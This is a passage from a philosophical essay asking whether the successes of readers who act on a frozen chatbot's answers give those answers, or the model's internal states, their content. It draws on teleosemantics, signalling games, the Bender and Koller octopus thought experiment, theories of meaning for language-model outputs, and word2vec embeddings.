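Jacob questions how far this picture fits human communication. He defends a distinction between understanding a sentence and accepting it. The traveller could have understood "The last train leaves at 23:40" without believing it. Millikan holds that the function of ordinary declarative sentences is to produce true beliefs in hearers, since nobody could learn a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false. Jacob reports that Origgi and Sperber instead place an utterance's function at an earlier stage, in the process of understanding it, so a sentence can fulfil its function even if the reader then ignores it.

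The alternative draws on a conflict of interest that Sperber describes. A speaker benefits from being trusted whether or not she is truthful, but a hearer benefits from trusting her only if she is. Sperber and his colleagues therefore think that people evolved "epistemic vigilance", the habit of checking who is speaking and whether what they say is credible. If they are right, the traveller's journey is a poor guide to what the sentence was for, because the answer had to pass the traveller's own checks before she could act on it.

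Millikan can reply, as Jacob notes, that a thing may have a function and still often fail to perform it. Vervet behaviour supports this reply. Vervets too ignore callers they have found unreliable, yet nobody concludes that the function of an alarm call is merely to make other monkeys recognise it.

His other doubt is harder to answer. A woman in Paris who says "It is raining" on the telephone may mean it is raining in Chicago. Jacob argues that her hearer has to work out which city she has in mind. Millikan thinks understanding speech usually requires no such thoughts about the speaker's mind, and compares it with perceiving the world directly. If Jacob is right, readers of a chatbot may be looking for a speaker's intention that does not exist, though they can often use their own question instead. The traveller had asked about trains to her home town, so she took the answer to be about those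 trains. Her question helped settle what the printed sentence was about before she left the table, and so before she could succeed or fail.

### Signs that describe and direct

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. Millikan gives the call two contents. It describes the situation, roughly as "here's food now", and it directs the chicks to come and eat. She names such signs pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. The call leads straight to the behaviour, without the chick first forming a belief about food and then consulting its desire to eat. Millikan thinks vervet calls and bee dances are probably like this too, and so are some human sentences, such as "The meeting is adjourned" when the chair says it.

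She doesn't think every representation has both kinds of content. A belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard only describes, and a desire only directs. Artiga argues that her theory leaves no room for these exceptions. On the theory, every representation has a consumer that uses it to produce some effect. The representation describes whatever in the world explains how consumers produced that effect in the past. If directing an effect just means having the job of bringing it about, the representation also directs that effect. Both conclusions follow from the theory's account of what a representation is, so all representations would have to be pushmi-pullyu.

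An obvious solution is to say that a sign directs only if it is tied to a definite response. Papineau and Millikan have both written in this spirit. "The last train leaves at 23:40" would then only describe, because readers respond to it in different ways, such as planning a walk, asking for a lift or making a bet. Artiga replies that describing also needs a definite effect, because nothing determines which condition a sign represents unless it has the function of producing a particular effect or set of effects.

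This reply conflicts with how success semantics dealt with the traveller, where the variety of actions helped because the departure time was the one condition they all shared. If Artiga is right, a reader's freedom to do almost anything with an answer threatens the answer's content unless those uses have some effect in common. Millikan can say that they do, since the answer's function is to produce a true belief every time. But what makes the belief true depends on the belief's content, which needs its own explanation. Readers' successes may help explain that content, but they would give content to the belief first and to the answer only through the belief.

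### A code with two signals

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a model of signalling in his book *Convention* (1969). One of his simple cases was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). Because the signals mean nothing at the start, we can use the model to work out how far success can determine a sign's content.

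In the simplest version, chance puts the world in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and gives signal 1 or signal 2. The receiver sees only the signal and performs act 1 or act 2. If the act has the same number as the state, each player gets a payoff of 1, and otherwise each gets 0. Let a be the probability that the sender gives signal 1 in state 1, and b the probability that she gives it in state 2. Let c be the probability that the receiver performs act 1 after signal 1, and d the probability that he performs it after signal 2. An act can match the state in four ways, and adding them up gives:

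> P(success) = ½[ac + (1 − a)d + b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − d)]
>
> = ½[1 + (a − b)(c − d)]

The difference a − b measures how much the signal depends on the state, and c − d measures how much the act depends on the signal. If either is zero, the players succeed half the time, which is no better than guessing. They always succeed if both differences are 1, so that signal 1 goes with state 1 and act 1, or if both are −1, so that signal 1 goes with state 2 and act 2. Lewis called these two arrangements signalling systems, and nothing in the game favours one over the other.

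Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, shows how players can arrive at one of them without planning or a shared language. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls of one colour for signal 1 and another colour for signal 2. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with a different colour of ball for each of the two acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn to decide what to do. After a success, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour.

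Suppose that every urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the first round the state is 1, the sender happens to draw signal 2, and the receiver happens to draw act 1. They succeed, so each adds a ball. Now a is 1/3, because two of the three balls in the sender's urn for state 1 are for signal 2. Similarly, d is 2/3, while b and c are still 1/2. The formula gives:

> P(success) = ½[1 + (−1/6)(−1/6)] = 37/72 ≈ 0.514

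One successful round has raised their chance of success from 50 per cent to a little over 51, and has made them more likely to settle on the system in which signal 2 goes with state 1. A different first success could have favoured the other system. Skyrms reports a proof that this kind of learning ends in one of the two signalling systems with probability one.

When it does, the receiver's successes help to explain why the sender signals as she does. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao 2017) uses this fact to define functional content, which it distinguishes from informational content. Informational content depends only on how a signal changes the probabilities of the states. If the players settle on the system that the first round favoured, the informational content of signal 2 is that it raises the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 1. That content would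 be the same even if the receiver always chose the wrong act.

A signal has functional content only if some process of selection, which can include learning, is holding the players at an equilibrium. The content is the state or states in which responding to the signal gives both players a higher payoff than their average without signals, which here is 0.5. Responding to signal 2 with act 1 gives them a payoff of 1 in state 1, so the functional content of signal 2 is state 1. If the receiver were always wrong, it would get a payoff of 0 and the signals would have no functional content.

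Functional content can be false, as a courtship example from Shea and colleagues shows. Females gain only by mating with high-quality males. High-quality males always give a costly signal, and low-quality males sometimes give it. In equilibrium, a male who gives the signal is as likely to be of low quality as of high, and females accept half of these males, so the information in the signal rules out neither kind of male. But the male and the female both do better than they would without signals only when the male is of high quality. The signal's functional content is therefore that the male is of high quality, which is false when a low-quality male misrepresents himself by giving it.

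### A sender that cannot learn

Barrett and Skyrms (2017), in *Self-assembling Games*, also consider what they call a cue-reading game, in which only the receiver learns. The sender responds to each state in a fixed way, and the receiver finds out by trial and error how to use those responses. A reader who consults a frozen model is in the receiver's position.

Let the sender always give signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, and let the receiver start again with one ball for each act. After signal 1, act 1 always succeeds and act 2 always fails, so only the balls for act 1 multiply. After n successes with that signal, the urn holds n + 1 balls for act 1 and one for act 2:

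> P(success after signal 1) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Eight successes bring the probability to 0.9, which takes about eleven attempts on average. Barrett and Skyrms also find that receivers learn very quickly in simulations of this game, since they don't have to wait for a sender to settle on a code. Readers of a real chatbot have a large advantage over this receiver because they already know English. From their successes and failures, they mainly learn how far to trust the answers.

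The receiver's successes therefore explain the receiver's habits but not the sender's. If the sender also gains nothing from these successes, there is no state in which both sides do better than they would without signals, so the signal has no functional content as Shea and colleagues define it. One could still work out a content for the receiver alone, as they do for a game in which the sender benefits from a signal only in one state and the receiver only in another. For a frozen chatbot, this calculation would show what its answers are worth to readers, but not what M represents.

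Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* gives a less demanding account, in which a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where the sender gives different signals in different states. Signals could then have content even if the players are not at an equilibrium now. But an equilibrium includes the receivers' habits as well as the sender's, so which equilibrium is nearest can depend on who is reading.

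### Two valleys

In a single environment, two groups of readers who use a frozen model's answers in opposite ways can't do equally well unless the answers are useless. Reversing the receiver's rule changes the sign of c − d, so the two groups' success rates add up to 1 and are equal only at 50 per cent. If one group succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the other succeeds 30 per cent. A chatbot, however, has readers in many environments.

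Jacob takes from Millikan an example in which quail make certain tracks in one area, and pheasants make the very same tracks in the area next to it. Suppose that a frozen model looks at photographs of bird tracks and prints "A" for narrow ones and "B" for broad ones. M is the state that leads it to print "A". In the north valley quail leave the narrow tracks and pheasants the broad ones, and in the south valley it is the other way round. The letters have no meaning in advance. Hunters photograph a track, read the letter and choose a quail net or a pheasant net. With 1,000 outings in each valley, half of them after narrow tracks, these would be the results:

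| Where they hunt | Successes if they treat "A" as quail | Successes if they treat "A" as pheasant |
|---|---|---|
| North valley | 1,000 | 0 |
| South valley | 0 | 1,000 |

The hunters in each valley soon learn the convention that works there, and from then on they all succeed every time. According to borrowed success, M's truth condition in the north is that a quail made the track, and in the south that a pheasant did.

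A defender who lets M's content vary with the place, as the content of "It is raining" does, still has a problem when two readers in the same place act differently. Suppose a southern hunter visits a friend in the north, and they read the same "A" on the same screen about the same track. She reaches for a quail net, and he reaches for a pheasant net out of habit. A quail would guarantee her success, and a pheasant his. If each reader's success gives M a truth condition, a single occurrence of M has two that cannot both hold. If the truth condition must guarantee success for everyone who acts on the answer, M has none, since no bird would satisfy both hunters.

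The visitor's friend would surely say that he has misread the answer, because the photograph comes from the north. That response relies on the fact that narrow tracks go with quail in the north, which is a fact about information and doesn't depend on whether any hunter succeeds. M might instead represent a narrow track and neither bird. Artiga mentions teleosemantic theories on which content depends only on what the producer has the job of detecting, and those theories might well support this answer. The hunters' successes don't support it, since a narrow track doesn't help them if they have brought the wrong net.

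Opposite conventions occur in ordinary writing too. If a chatbot prints "The clinic is closed on 5/6", a British reader takes this to mean 5 June, and an American takes it to mean 6 May. The words alone leave the date open, and each reader completes the meaning from the convention used at home, not from whether acting on it succeeds. If the clinic closes on 5 June, only the British reader is well informed, but each would have understood the sentence the same way whichever day it closed.

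### Signal or cue

Whether an answer from a frozen model is a signal or a cue depends partly on the audience. Barrett and Skyrms note that vervets understand the alarm calls of the superb starling. If those calls evolved to warn other starlings, they are signals to starlings but only cues to vervets, even if vervets find them useful. Similarly, a model's answers might be signals to the people who reviewed them in training but only cues to the people who use the model afterwards.

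However, a young vervet's escapes also had no part in the evolution of the eagle call, and the call is still a signal to it. The call evolved because it helped earlier monkeys escape in the same way. Model answers could be signals to today's readers for the same reason if the reviewers had acted on answers as readers do. But the reviewers mostly compared answers on a screen, and training adjusted the model to their preferences.

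Barrett and Skyrms also describe a game with this structure, where the receiver's responses are fixed and only the sender adapts. Their example is a group of frogs whose females preferred certain sounds, such as a low "chuck", before the males evolved calls that contain them. Signals with this origin can mislead, but Laidre and Johnstone report that one in splitfin fish, which first exploited the females' senses, later became a reliable guide to the male's quality. Answers that please reviewers may likewise be reliable about trains, especially if the reviewers check them.

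The printed sentence is more plausibly a signal than M is. Its words come from a language that speakers and hearers have maintained because both benefit, and the train company published "23:40" in its timetable so that passengers would catch their trains. The model passes on the timetable somewhat as monkeys that have not seen a predator sometimes repeat an alarm. M has no such history. A reader never sees it, and an engineer who could detect it might use it to predict when trains leave, as a predator uses the rustle to find the mouse.

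Barrett and Skyrms add that the difference between the games may be one of degree. A cue-reading game looks more like a signalling game if the receiver's success also strengthens the sender's habits. Even without retraining, something like this could happen if a company kept its useful models in service and withdrew the others. But the company would keep or withdraw each model as a whole, so M could stay in service while sending every traveller to the station half an hour late, if enough other people liked its recipes.

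## The octopus on the telegraph cable

A well-known thought experiment about an octopus suggests that the history of the words in a chatbot's answer is not enough to make the answer true or false independently of what happens to a reader who acts on it.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), use the octopus to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Ann and Ben, whom the paper calls A and B, are each stranded alone on an uninhabited island. Earlier visitors left telegraphs joined by an undersea cable, which the two use to send each other messages. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how Ben will answer Ann. He also notices that certain words occur in similar contexts, although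 he couldn't pick out a coconut if shown one beside a mango. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering Ann in Ben's place.

Whether the octopus can pass for Ben depends on what Ann writes about. Small talk is easy, since a reply only has to fit what came before. Then Ann invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what Ben thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but Ben often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and Ann may well be satisfied. Later, a bear chases Ann, and she grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer, and the bear eats Ann before she discovers the deception.

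Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means working out i. The language also has a set of pairs (e, s), where s is the standing meaning e has no matter who uses it. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits her intent. The hearer works back from e to s and then, using what he knows about her and the situation, from s to i. The octopus has only encountered the expressions. When Ann reads its message "Cool idea, great job!", she supplies the standing meaning from her knowledge of English and the intent from her beliefs about Ben. On their view, Ann therefore supplies all of the message's meaning.

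### If the advice works

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about Ann's emergency. One of its replies recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Chatbots now answer such questions much better, so we should also ask what follows if the octopus sends good advice.

Suppose the octopus replies, "Bears don't attack people with sticks". He has never seen this sentence and has put it together from patterns in the old messages. Suppose also that he stopped learning when he cut the cable, which makes him more like a frozen model. Ann turns round, stands still and holds up a stick in each hand. The bear looks at her for a while and walks away.

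Nothing gained content when the bear left. By Whyte's formula, Ann's belief already had a truth condition, because standing there with the sticks would succeed if bears don't attack people holding sticks. If the bear had attacked, the belief would have been false, but its truth condition would have been the same. Her escape is not strong evidence that the belief is true, since the bear may not have been hungry.

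Ann's success could help determine what the sentence means only if the words are ambiguous, and they are. "Bears don't attack people with sticks" can mean that bears don't attack people who have sticks, or that bears don't use sticks as weapons. Her action would succeed if the first reading were true, while the second is true but has no bearing on whether she succeeds. A version of borrowed success for sentences would therefore choose the first reading. But it could do so only because Ann had already understood the sentence that way, as the reading that answered her question. If she had taken it as a remark about how bears fight, she would have kept running, and her survival would have depended on whether she could outrun the bear.

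Bender and Koller instead judge communication by whether the listener correctly works out the speaker's intent. By that standard, the octopus's message fails even though it saves Ann's life, because the octopus had no intent about bears for her to work out. If Ben had sent the same words and Ann had understood him, communication would have succeeded even if the bear had then killed her.

### Sentences with a history

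In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) separates theories of how thoughts get their content from theories of how sentences get theirs. He doubts that language models meet the conditions for contentful thought, partly because he considers fine-tuning too minor a part of training to satisfy them. But he argues that their sentences can still be meaningful, because anyone who produces a sentence relies on a language that already exists, whereas an animal can see a bear without a language.

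One of the theories he applies is Millikan's, in which words and grammatical forms have been repeatedly copied because their effects benefit both speakers and hearers. She calls such an effect a "stabilizing function". A declarative sentence produces a true belief through a mapping from sentences to states of affairs, much as the bee dance maps onto the location of nectar. This mapping gives the sentence its truth condition.

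The octopus's sentence is new, but "bears", "attack", "sticks" and the declarative form all have histories of this kind, and the mapping connects their combination with facts about bears. The sentence can therefore have a truth condition even though the octopus has no belief about bears. It would have the same truth condition if Ann had ignored it, because a sentence can have a function without performing it.

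On this account, the successes of earlier speakers and hearers explain what words mean. People warned their friends about bears, and friends who believed them stayed out of trouble. Ann's escape comes too late to explain why the words in her message mean what they do. In this respect she is like a young vervet hearing its first eagle call. If she later tells Ben the story, her escape may become a very small part of the history of those words. Readers who do well by following a chatbot's advice may contribute to that history too. But they would be helping to maintain English, and that doesn't require a contentful state in the octopus or the chatbot.

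Marks can look like English without sharing this history. Grindrod recalls Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand. The marks mean nothing, because the function of the words plays no part in explaining how they got there. Grindrod draws the same conclusion about a bigram model, a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. A large language model is different, he argues, because its training made it sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word where they did, so what people used the word for helps explain why the model produces it.

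It is hard to say where the difference between the two programs begins. A bigram model prints "people" after "attack" because English speakers have often put those words together, and they did so to tell one another about attacks on people. So the function of the words explains something about the bigram model's output too, though not much about a whole sentence. Engineers could build a series of models that look back at two words, ten words or ten thousand, and meaning doesn't obviously start at any step. Grindrod himself says the proposal needs further investigation, and that the function plays a different explanatory role in models than in people.

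The octopus seems to meet Grindrod's condition at least as well as a language model does. He learned where Ben used each word, and Ben used words where they would tell Ann something. He also needs Ann to believe his messages, because she would stop writing to him if she realised that he wasn't Ben. A false message would suit him just as well as a true one if she never found out, but the same is true of a liar. A liar's sentence can be false only because it still has the truth condition that honest speakers and their hearers gave it.

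### Producers and consumers of names

Grindrod also applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory of names, in which "producer" and "consumer" have different meanings. For Millikan, Ann is the consumer of the octopus's message because she acts on it, whereas Evans calls someone a consumer if they use a name but depend on other people's contact with the thing it names.

Suppose Ann has met the bear before, calls him Bruno, and has told Ben that he steals fish and has a torn ear. On Evans's account, "Bruno" belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Some of the information may be false. Ann is a producer, because she can recognise the bear and add what she learns about him. Ben, who has never seen the bear, is a consumer, as everyone alive today is with the name "Aristotle". Ben still refers to the bear when he uses the name, so if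 he writes "Bruno is asleep" while Bruno is chasing Ann, he says something false about the bear.

Bender and Koller pointed out that the octopus couldn't pick out the things his words refer to. Ben couldn't pick out Bruno from a row of bears either, so that inability alone doesn't stop a name from referring. But Ben has first-hand knowledge of ropes, sticks and probably other bears, whereas the octopus depends on other people's contact with things for all of his words. Grindrod thinks language models are in the same position. He welcomes this result as a concession to the sceptics, since it means that models can use names but have no part in the direct contact with things that makes naming possible.

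To be consumers in a naming practice, models must have stored the information it contains. As evidence that they have, Grindrod cites how flexibly they answer questions and rephrase, and tests in which they sort names into kinds. For example, given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", a model must label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. The sorting tests are modest evidence, since someone can know that Bruno is an animal and very little else about him. Answers to questions are better evidence, because they may draw on much more of the practice's information.

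Evans required more than stored information. Because several people or animals can have the same name, a speaker must also show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod considers a version of the theory without this requirement. If Ben also has an uncle called Bruno, something else must then determine which Bruno the octopus's messages are about. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal, called futurism, that events after an utterance, such as how the conversation continues, can determine what a word in it referred to.

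Under futurism, readers play an unusually large part in fixing what a sentence means. Ann could make it true that "Bruno" referred to the bear by replying either "I held up the sticks and he left" or "I held up the sticks and he bit me". Her reply can settle the reference whether or not the advice worked.

### Without a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so her hearers naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment, and on that reading the sentence is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal.

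The example also counts against borrowed success for sentences. If Sita's hearers need a bat for a cricket match, they can go to the window and get one. They succeed because they believe there is a cricket bat there, but what she said is still false. At least when the speaker is a person, her hearers' success does not override what she meant.

If Ben had sent the message about bears, his intention would have settled who was holding the sticks. The octopus intended to pass for Ben, but he had no thought about bears or sticks that could settle it. On this view, neither the octopus's message nor a chatbot's answer has a literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept implicit intentions, which a speaker need not be able to put into words, but they argue that a model could at most have an implicit intention to predict tokens.

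They explain why the answers are useful by what they call "ersatz meaning". Readers treat the words as if a competent speaker had produced them, and they do best to choose the interpretation likely to teach them the most. Ann therefore takes the message to be about people holding sticks. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use the same principle to argue that the outputs really are meaningful. On that argument, the benefits to readers come close to determining what a printed sentence means. But those benefits are true beliefs and knowledge, so the principle works only if readers' beliefs already have truth conditions.

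Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. Oddly, this means that if the octopus had re-sent an old message of Ben's word for word, it would presumably have kept Ben's meaning, but the same words have no meaning if he composes them himself. Ann would read the same sentence, hold up the same sticks and survive in either case, so her success can't explain the difference.

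They also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If nothing else about the training data changed, a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights and print the same answers. They conclude that the meanings of the words make no difference to what the model prints. However, the change would make no difference to a photocopier's output either, and they accept that its copies are meaningful. The argument is a bigger problem for Grindrod, who needs the functions of words to help explain why a model produces them. He could reply that a cause can explain an effect even if something else would have had the same effect. For example, a bear explains the tracks on Ann's beach, although a prankster could have made identical ones.

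### What the designers wanted

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler attributes the necessary intention to the people who designed the model. He imagines that he and his son, also called Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough. Likewise, a thermostat can display a truth about the temperature because its makers designed it to do so. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers wanted it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions.

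Wheeler rejects Steffen Koch's suggestion that a model inherits the reference of names from the writers of its training texts, as a person picks up a name in conversation. He says that training uses those texts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books. He supports this partly with ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence. But he agrees that the texts matter. He thinks that if an exact duplicate of a language model came into existence by accident, without designers or human texts behind it, its outputs would not be true.

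Nobody designed the octopus to answer questions. He sends messages because he is lonely, and he doesn't care whether they are true. Wheeler's account therefore seems to give the message Ann receives no truth value. But if a hiker with a bear behind her got the same sentence from a chatbot, it would be true or false on his account. The two women could do the same thing for the same reason and both survive. Wheeler also cites Millikan's explanation of how language can have purposes without a designer, and he could use it to give the octopus's message a truth value. But then the history of the words would be enough, and the chatbot's sentence wouldn't need its designers' intentions to be true or false either.

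His account handles the ambiguity better. Designers who want relevant answers presumably want the sentence to mean that bears don't bother people who are holding sticks, since only that reading helps the hiker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that such a general aim cannot replace an intention about these particular words. The designers may also have had a different aim. If a company built its chatbot to improvise adventure stories and the hiker opened it by mistake, the sentence would be a line of fiction, even if it helped her.

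### A fiction that people adopt

Ruyant holds that every conversation with a chatbot is a fiction. The words on the screen are like props in a game of make-believe that help the user imagine how a conversation would go. He reaches the same conclusion as Fintan Mallory, who holds that chatbot conversations are literally meaningless but meaningful within the fiction. Someone who takes the answers as statements about the world is misusing the model, as a visitor to Brussels would misuse a map of Lisbon. Using the map in Brussels doesn't make it inaccurate, because it represents Lisbon.

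The visitor might still reach the station by following the map, but that would not make it a map of Brussels. If the comparison holds, Ann's escape doesn't make the octopus's message a statement about bears. But the comparison fits chatbots poorly, because the visitor would succeed once by luck, while a chatbot's readers regularly do well when they follow its answers.

Ann thinks she is writing to Ben, so she is not playing make-believe. She is more like the chatbot users who believe they are talking to a knowledgeable agent. Ruyant calls this a delusion and blames the companies that encourage it, but he also says that people can make a fiction real by adopting it. When engineers use a model to imagine a bridge, the bridge remains a fiction until someone builds it. Similarly, an email that a chatbot drafts becomes a real email when a person sends it as her own. If Ann shouts "Bears don't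 attack people with sticks!" to another castaway, she becomes responsible for the sentence, and it is true or false because she has asserted it. This happens when she shouts, whatever the bear does next.

Ruyant's theory allows readers' successes to matter in one way. He holds that what a model represents depends on norms for using it, which can come from its makers, from institutions or from established practice. These norms also change depending on how well the model serves its purpose. If millions of people ask chatbots about bears and trains and mostly succeed when they act on the answers, reading the answers as statements about the world could become the normal use. Ruyant thinks that many people instead use the models mainly to work on texts, and converse with them only playfully or as a means to an end. He gives no figures, but a survey could investigate how people use chatbots.

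If he is wrong about what most users do, their successes may already have helped give chatbot answers truth conditions, much as earlier hearers' successes helped maintain the conventions of English. A single reader's success would add very little, and the answer would have its truth condition before she acted on it. The norm would also apply only to the sentences people read, because people have no practice of interpreting the activation patterns that produce those sentences.

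## Word vectors and the consumers inside the network

Later parts of a chatbot's network use its internal activation patterns, though nobody reads them. If those parts count as consumers in Millikan's sense, an internal state can have content even though people have no practice of interpreting it. Its content then depends on what the later parts need to perform their function, and readers' successes matter only if helping readers is part of that function.

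Word2vec, a program that Tomáš Mikolov and his colleagues released in 2013, turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that researchers also call an embedding. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, uses a consumer-based version of teleosemantics to work out what such vectors represent. He begins with word2vec because it is fairly simple and, unlike a chat model, involves no fine-tuning.

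### How word2vec makes a vector

In one version of the program, called skip-gram, every word has one vector for when it is the central word and another for when it is a neighbour. The program goes through a large amount of text and picks out pairs of words that occur close together, such as "train" and "station". It also makes up false pairs by choosing words at random, such as "train" and "custard". To score a pair, it multiplies the central word's vector v and the neighbour's vector u number by number and adds up the results. It then turns this score, written v·u, into a probability that the pair is real:

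> P(real pair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·u))

After each guess, the program adjusts the vectors to raise the scores of real pairs and lower those of false ones. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives this as the reason the method produces good vectors.

With only two numbers in each vector, we can follow one step by hand. Let the vector for "train" be (1, 0) and the vector for "station" be (0.5, 0.5). The score is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. The pair is real, so the program moves "train" towards "station" by an amount that depends on the remaining error. With a step size of 0.5:

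> new v = v + 0.5 × (1 − 0.62) × u ≈ (1.09, 0.09)

The probability rises to 0.64, even without the matching change to the vector for "station". After millions of steps like this, "train" and "tram" have similar vectors because they appear near similar words. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) describes the vectors as containing the information about words that was useful for the network's prediction task.

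The consumer of the vector for "train" is most naturally the step that scores word pairs. Its function is to distinguish real pairs from false ones, which it can do only if the vector matches the contexts in which "train" appears in the text. Whether any trains are running matters only through its effect on what people write. This supports Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive content of a word vector is a fact about the contexts in which the word appears.

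He also classifies the vectors as pushmi-pullyu representations, like the hen's food call. Presumably the vector for "train" both describes the word's usual neighbours and directs the scoring step to favour them. He distinguishes the content of a whole vector from the contents of its features, so a direction that separates singular nouns from plural ones could have its own content.

Mallory argues that changes from one vector to another correspond to changes in what they represent, just as changes in a bee's dance correspond to changes in where the nectar is. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". If the vectors represent facts about the contexts in which words appear, the corresponding change is that "queen" appears in sentences much like those containing "king", but more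 often with "she" and "her", so the arithmetic doesn't require the program to represent kings or queens themselves.

A neat pattern among word vectors does not show that anything uses it. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that critics of the early enthusiasm for word vectors found that some of their interesting properties did not correlate with the behavior of models that used them. On a consumer-based theory, a pattern that makes no difference to any consumer has no content.

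Suppose a library builds its search engine on these vectors. A reader types "tram" and finds the book she wants, even though its title uses the word "train" instead. Her success shows that the vectors are useful, but it wasn't used to make them.

### From an activation to an answer

The chain is longer in a chat model. The model turns the traveller's question into a series of vectors, one for each token, and passes them through many layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a small network then transforms the result. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the screen shows "23:40". M, the state that helps to cause this answer, occurs somewhere in the middle layers. The later layers use M, and the traveller reads the answer they produce.

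Some evidence suggests that later layers use states in this way. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on models that name capital cities. When a model answered that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, certain layers added a vector to their input. The researchers extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other countries. It tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Later layers therefore seem to rely on how one vector differs from another, at least for some tasks.

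The strongest argument for bringing readers in is based on the function of the layers after M. Companies train chatbots to give people answers they can use, and the job of these layers is to turn M into such an answer. They can help the traveller only if the last train leaves at 23:40, so that is M's truth condition, even if she doesn't know that M exists. In the same way, the brain state of the imaginary vervets in the crevice represented an eagle because their call helped the monkeys that heard it.

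An obvious objection is that users are too far down the chain from M to determine its content. The layer immediately after M receives some vectors and produces others, and the last step turns a vector into probabilities. In pretraining, these parts performed their function whenever the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. M could help them only if the text continued with "23:40", whether or not anyone caught a train. If the nearest consumer determines the content, M represents something about words, as a word2vec vector does.

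### Hearts, frogs and test benches

Functions in biology are often nested. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) says that the heart's function is to pump blood, and that we evolved hearts because they help spread oxygen and nutrients around the body. When a heart valve closes, it stops blood from flowing backwards, which helps the heart pump and so supply the muscles with oxygen. All these effects help explain why animals have heart valves. It would be arbitrary to say that closing is a function of the valve but supplying the muscles is not, and this favours the argument for including readers.

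Someone who thinks the nearest consumer determines content can reply that a heart valve isn't at fault for every failure further along. If a climber's muscles lack oxygen because the air is thin, her valves are still working properly. This is a fair point about malfunction, but it doesn't show that content depends only on the next part in the chain. The mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue uses the frog's visual state most directly, and it would work just as well on a lead pellet. Millikan gets the content "frog food" only because she looks further along, to the digestive system.

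Karen Neander doesn't follow her. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, Neander holds that perceptual states represent the features of the environment that they have the function of responding to. On this theory, the corresponding state in a toad represents something small, dark and moving, which is still outside the animal. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives the example of neurons in the brain area V1, which have the function of detecting edges in the scene in front of the eyes. They send signals to other neurons, but they represent edges, not those neurons. In the same way, M isn't restricted to representing vectors or tokens just because its nearest consumer is another layer.

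A better way to find the end of the chain is to look for the last effect that helps explain why the thing was selected. Suppose a laboratory grows hearts from different recipes, tests them by having them pump salt water through a tube, and keeps the recipes whose hearts move the most water. Surgeons later transplant some of these hearts, which keep the patients alive. The hearts have the selected function of moving liquid, but not of supplying oxygen, because the laboratory didn't keep the recipes for supplying anyone with oxygen. An ordinary heart does have the function of supplying oxygen, even though it may do exactly the same thing in the same patient's chest.

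Pretraining resembles the laboratory's test. The error depends on the next token in the text, and nothing that happens to a reader afterwards can change it. So the pretrained layers have been selected for predicting text rather than for getting travellers home. Preference training extends the test to the reviewers' choices, but not to what happens to travellers at the station. The argument for including readers is right that functions can be nested, but it fails for the frozen model because selection did not depend on what happened to readers, however many steps lie between M and the reader.

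If the laboratory's founders wanted hearts for transplant patients all along, then supplying oxygen could be the hearts' function as artefacts, whatever the test measured. Philosophers disagree about how far a designer's intentions determine an artefact's function, a debate that Mallory also takes up. A company's aim of helping readers could likewise give its chatbot a function. But nobody at the company chose M, and perhaps nobody could find it, whereas a pump's designer chooses its valves. One could answer that anyone who wants a machine to work also wants its parts to contribute, including parts she doesn't know about. M might then get a reader-directed function from the company's aims, but its content would be derived, like that of the mark on the fuel gauge.

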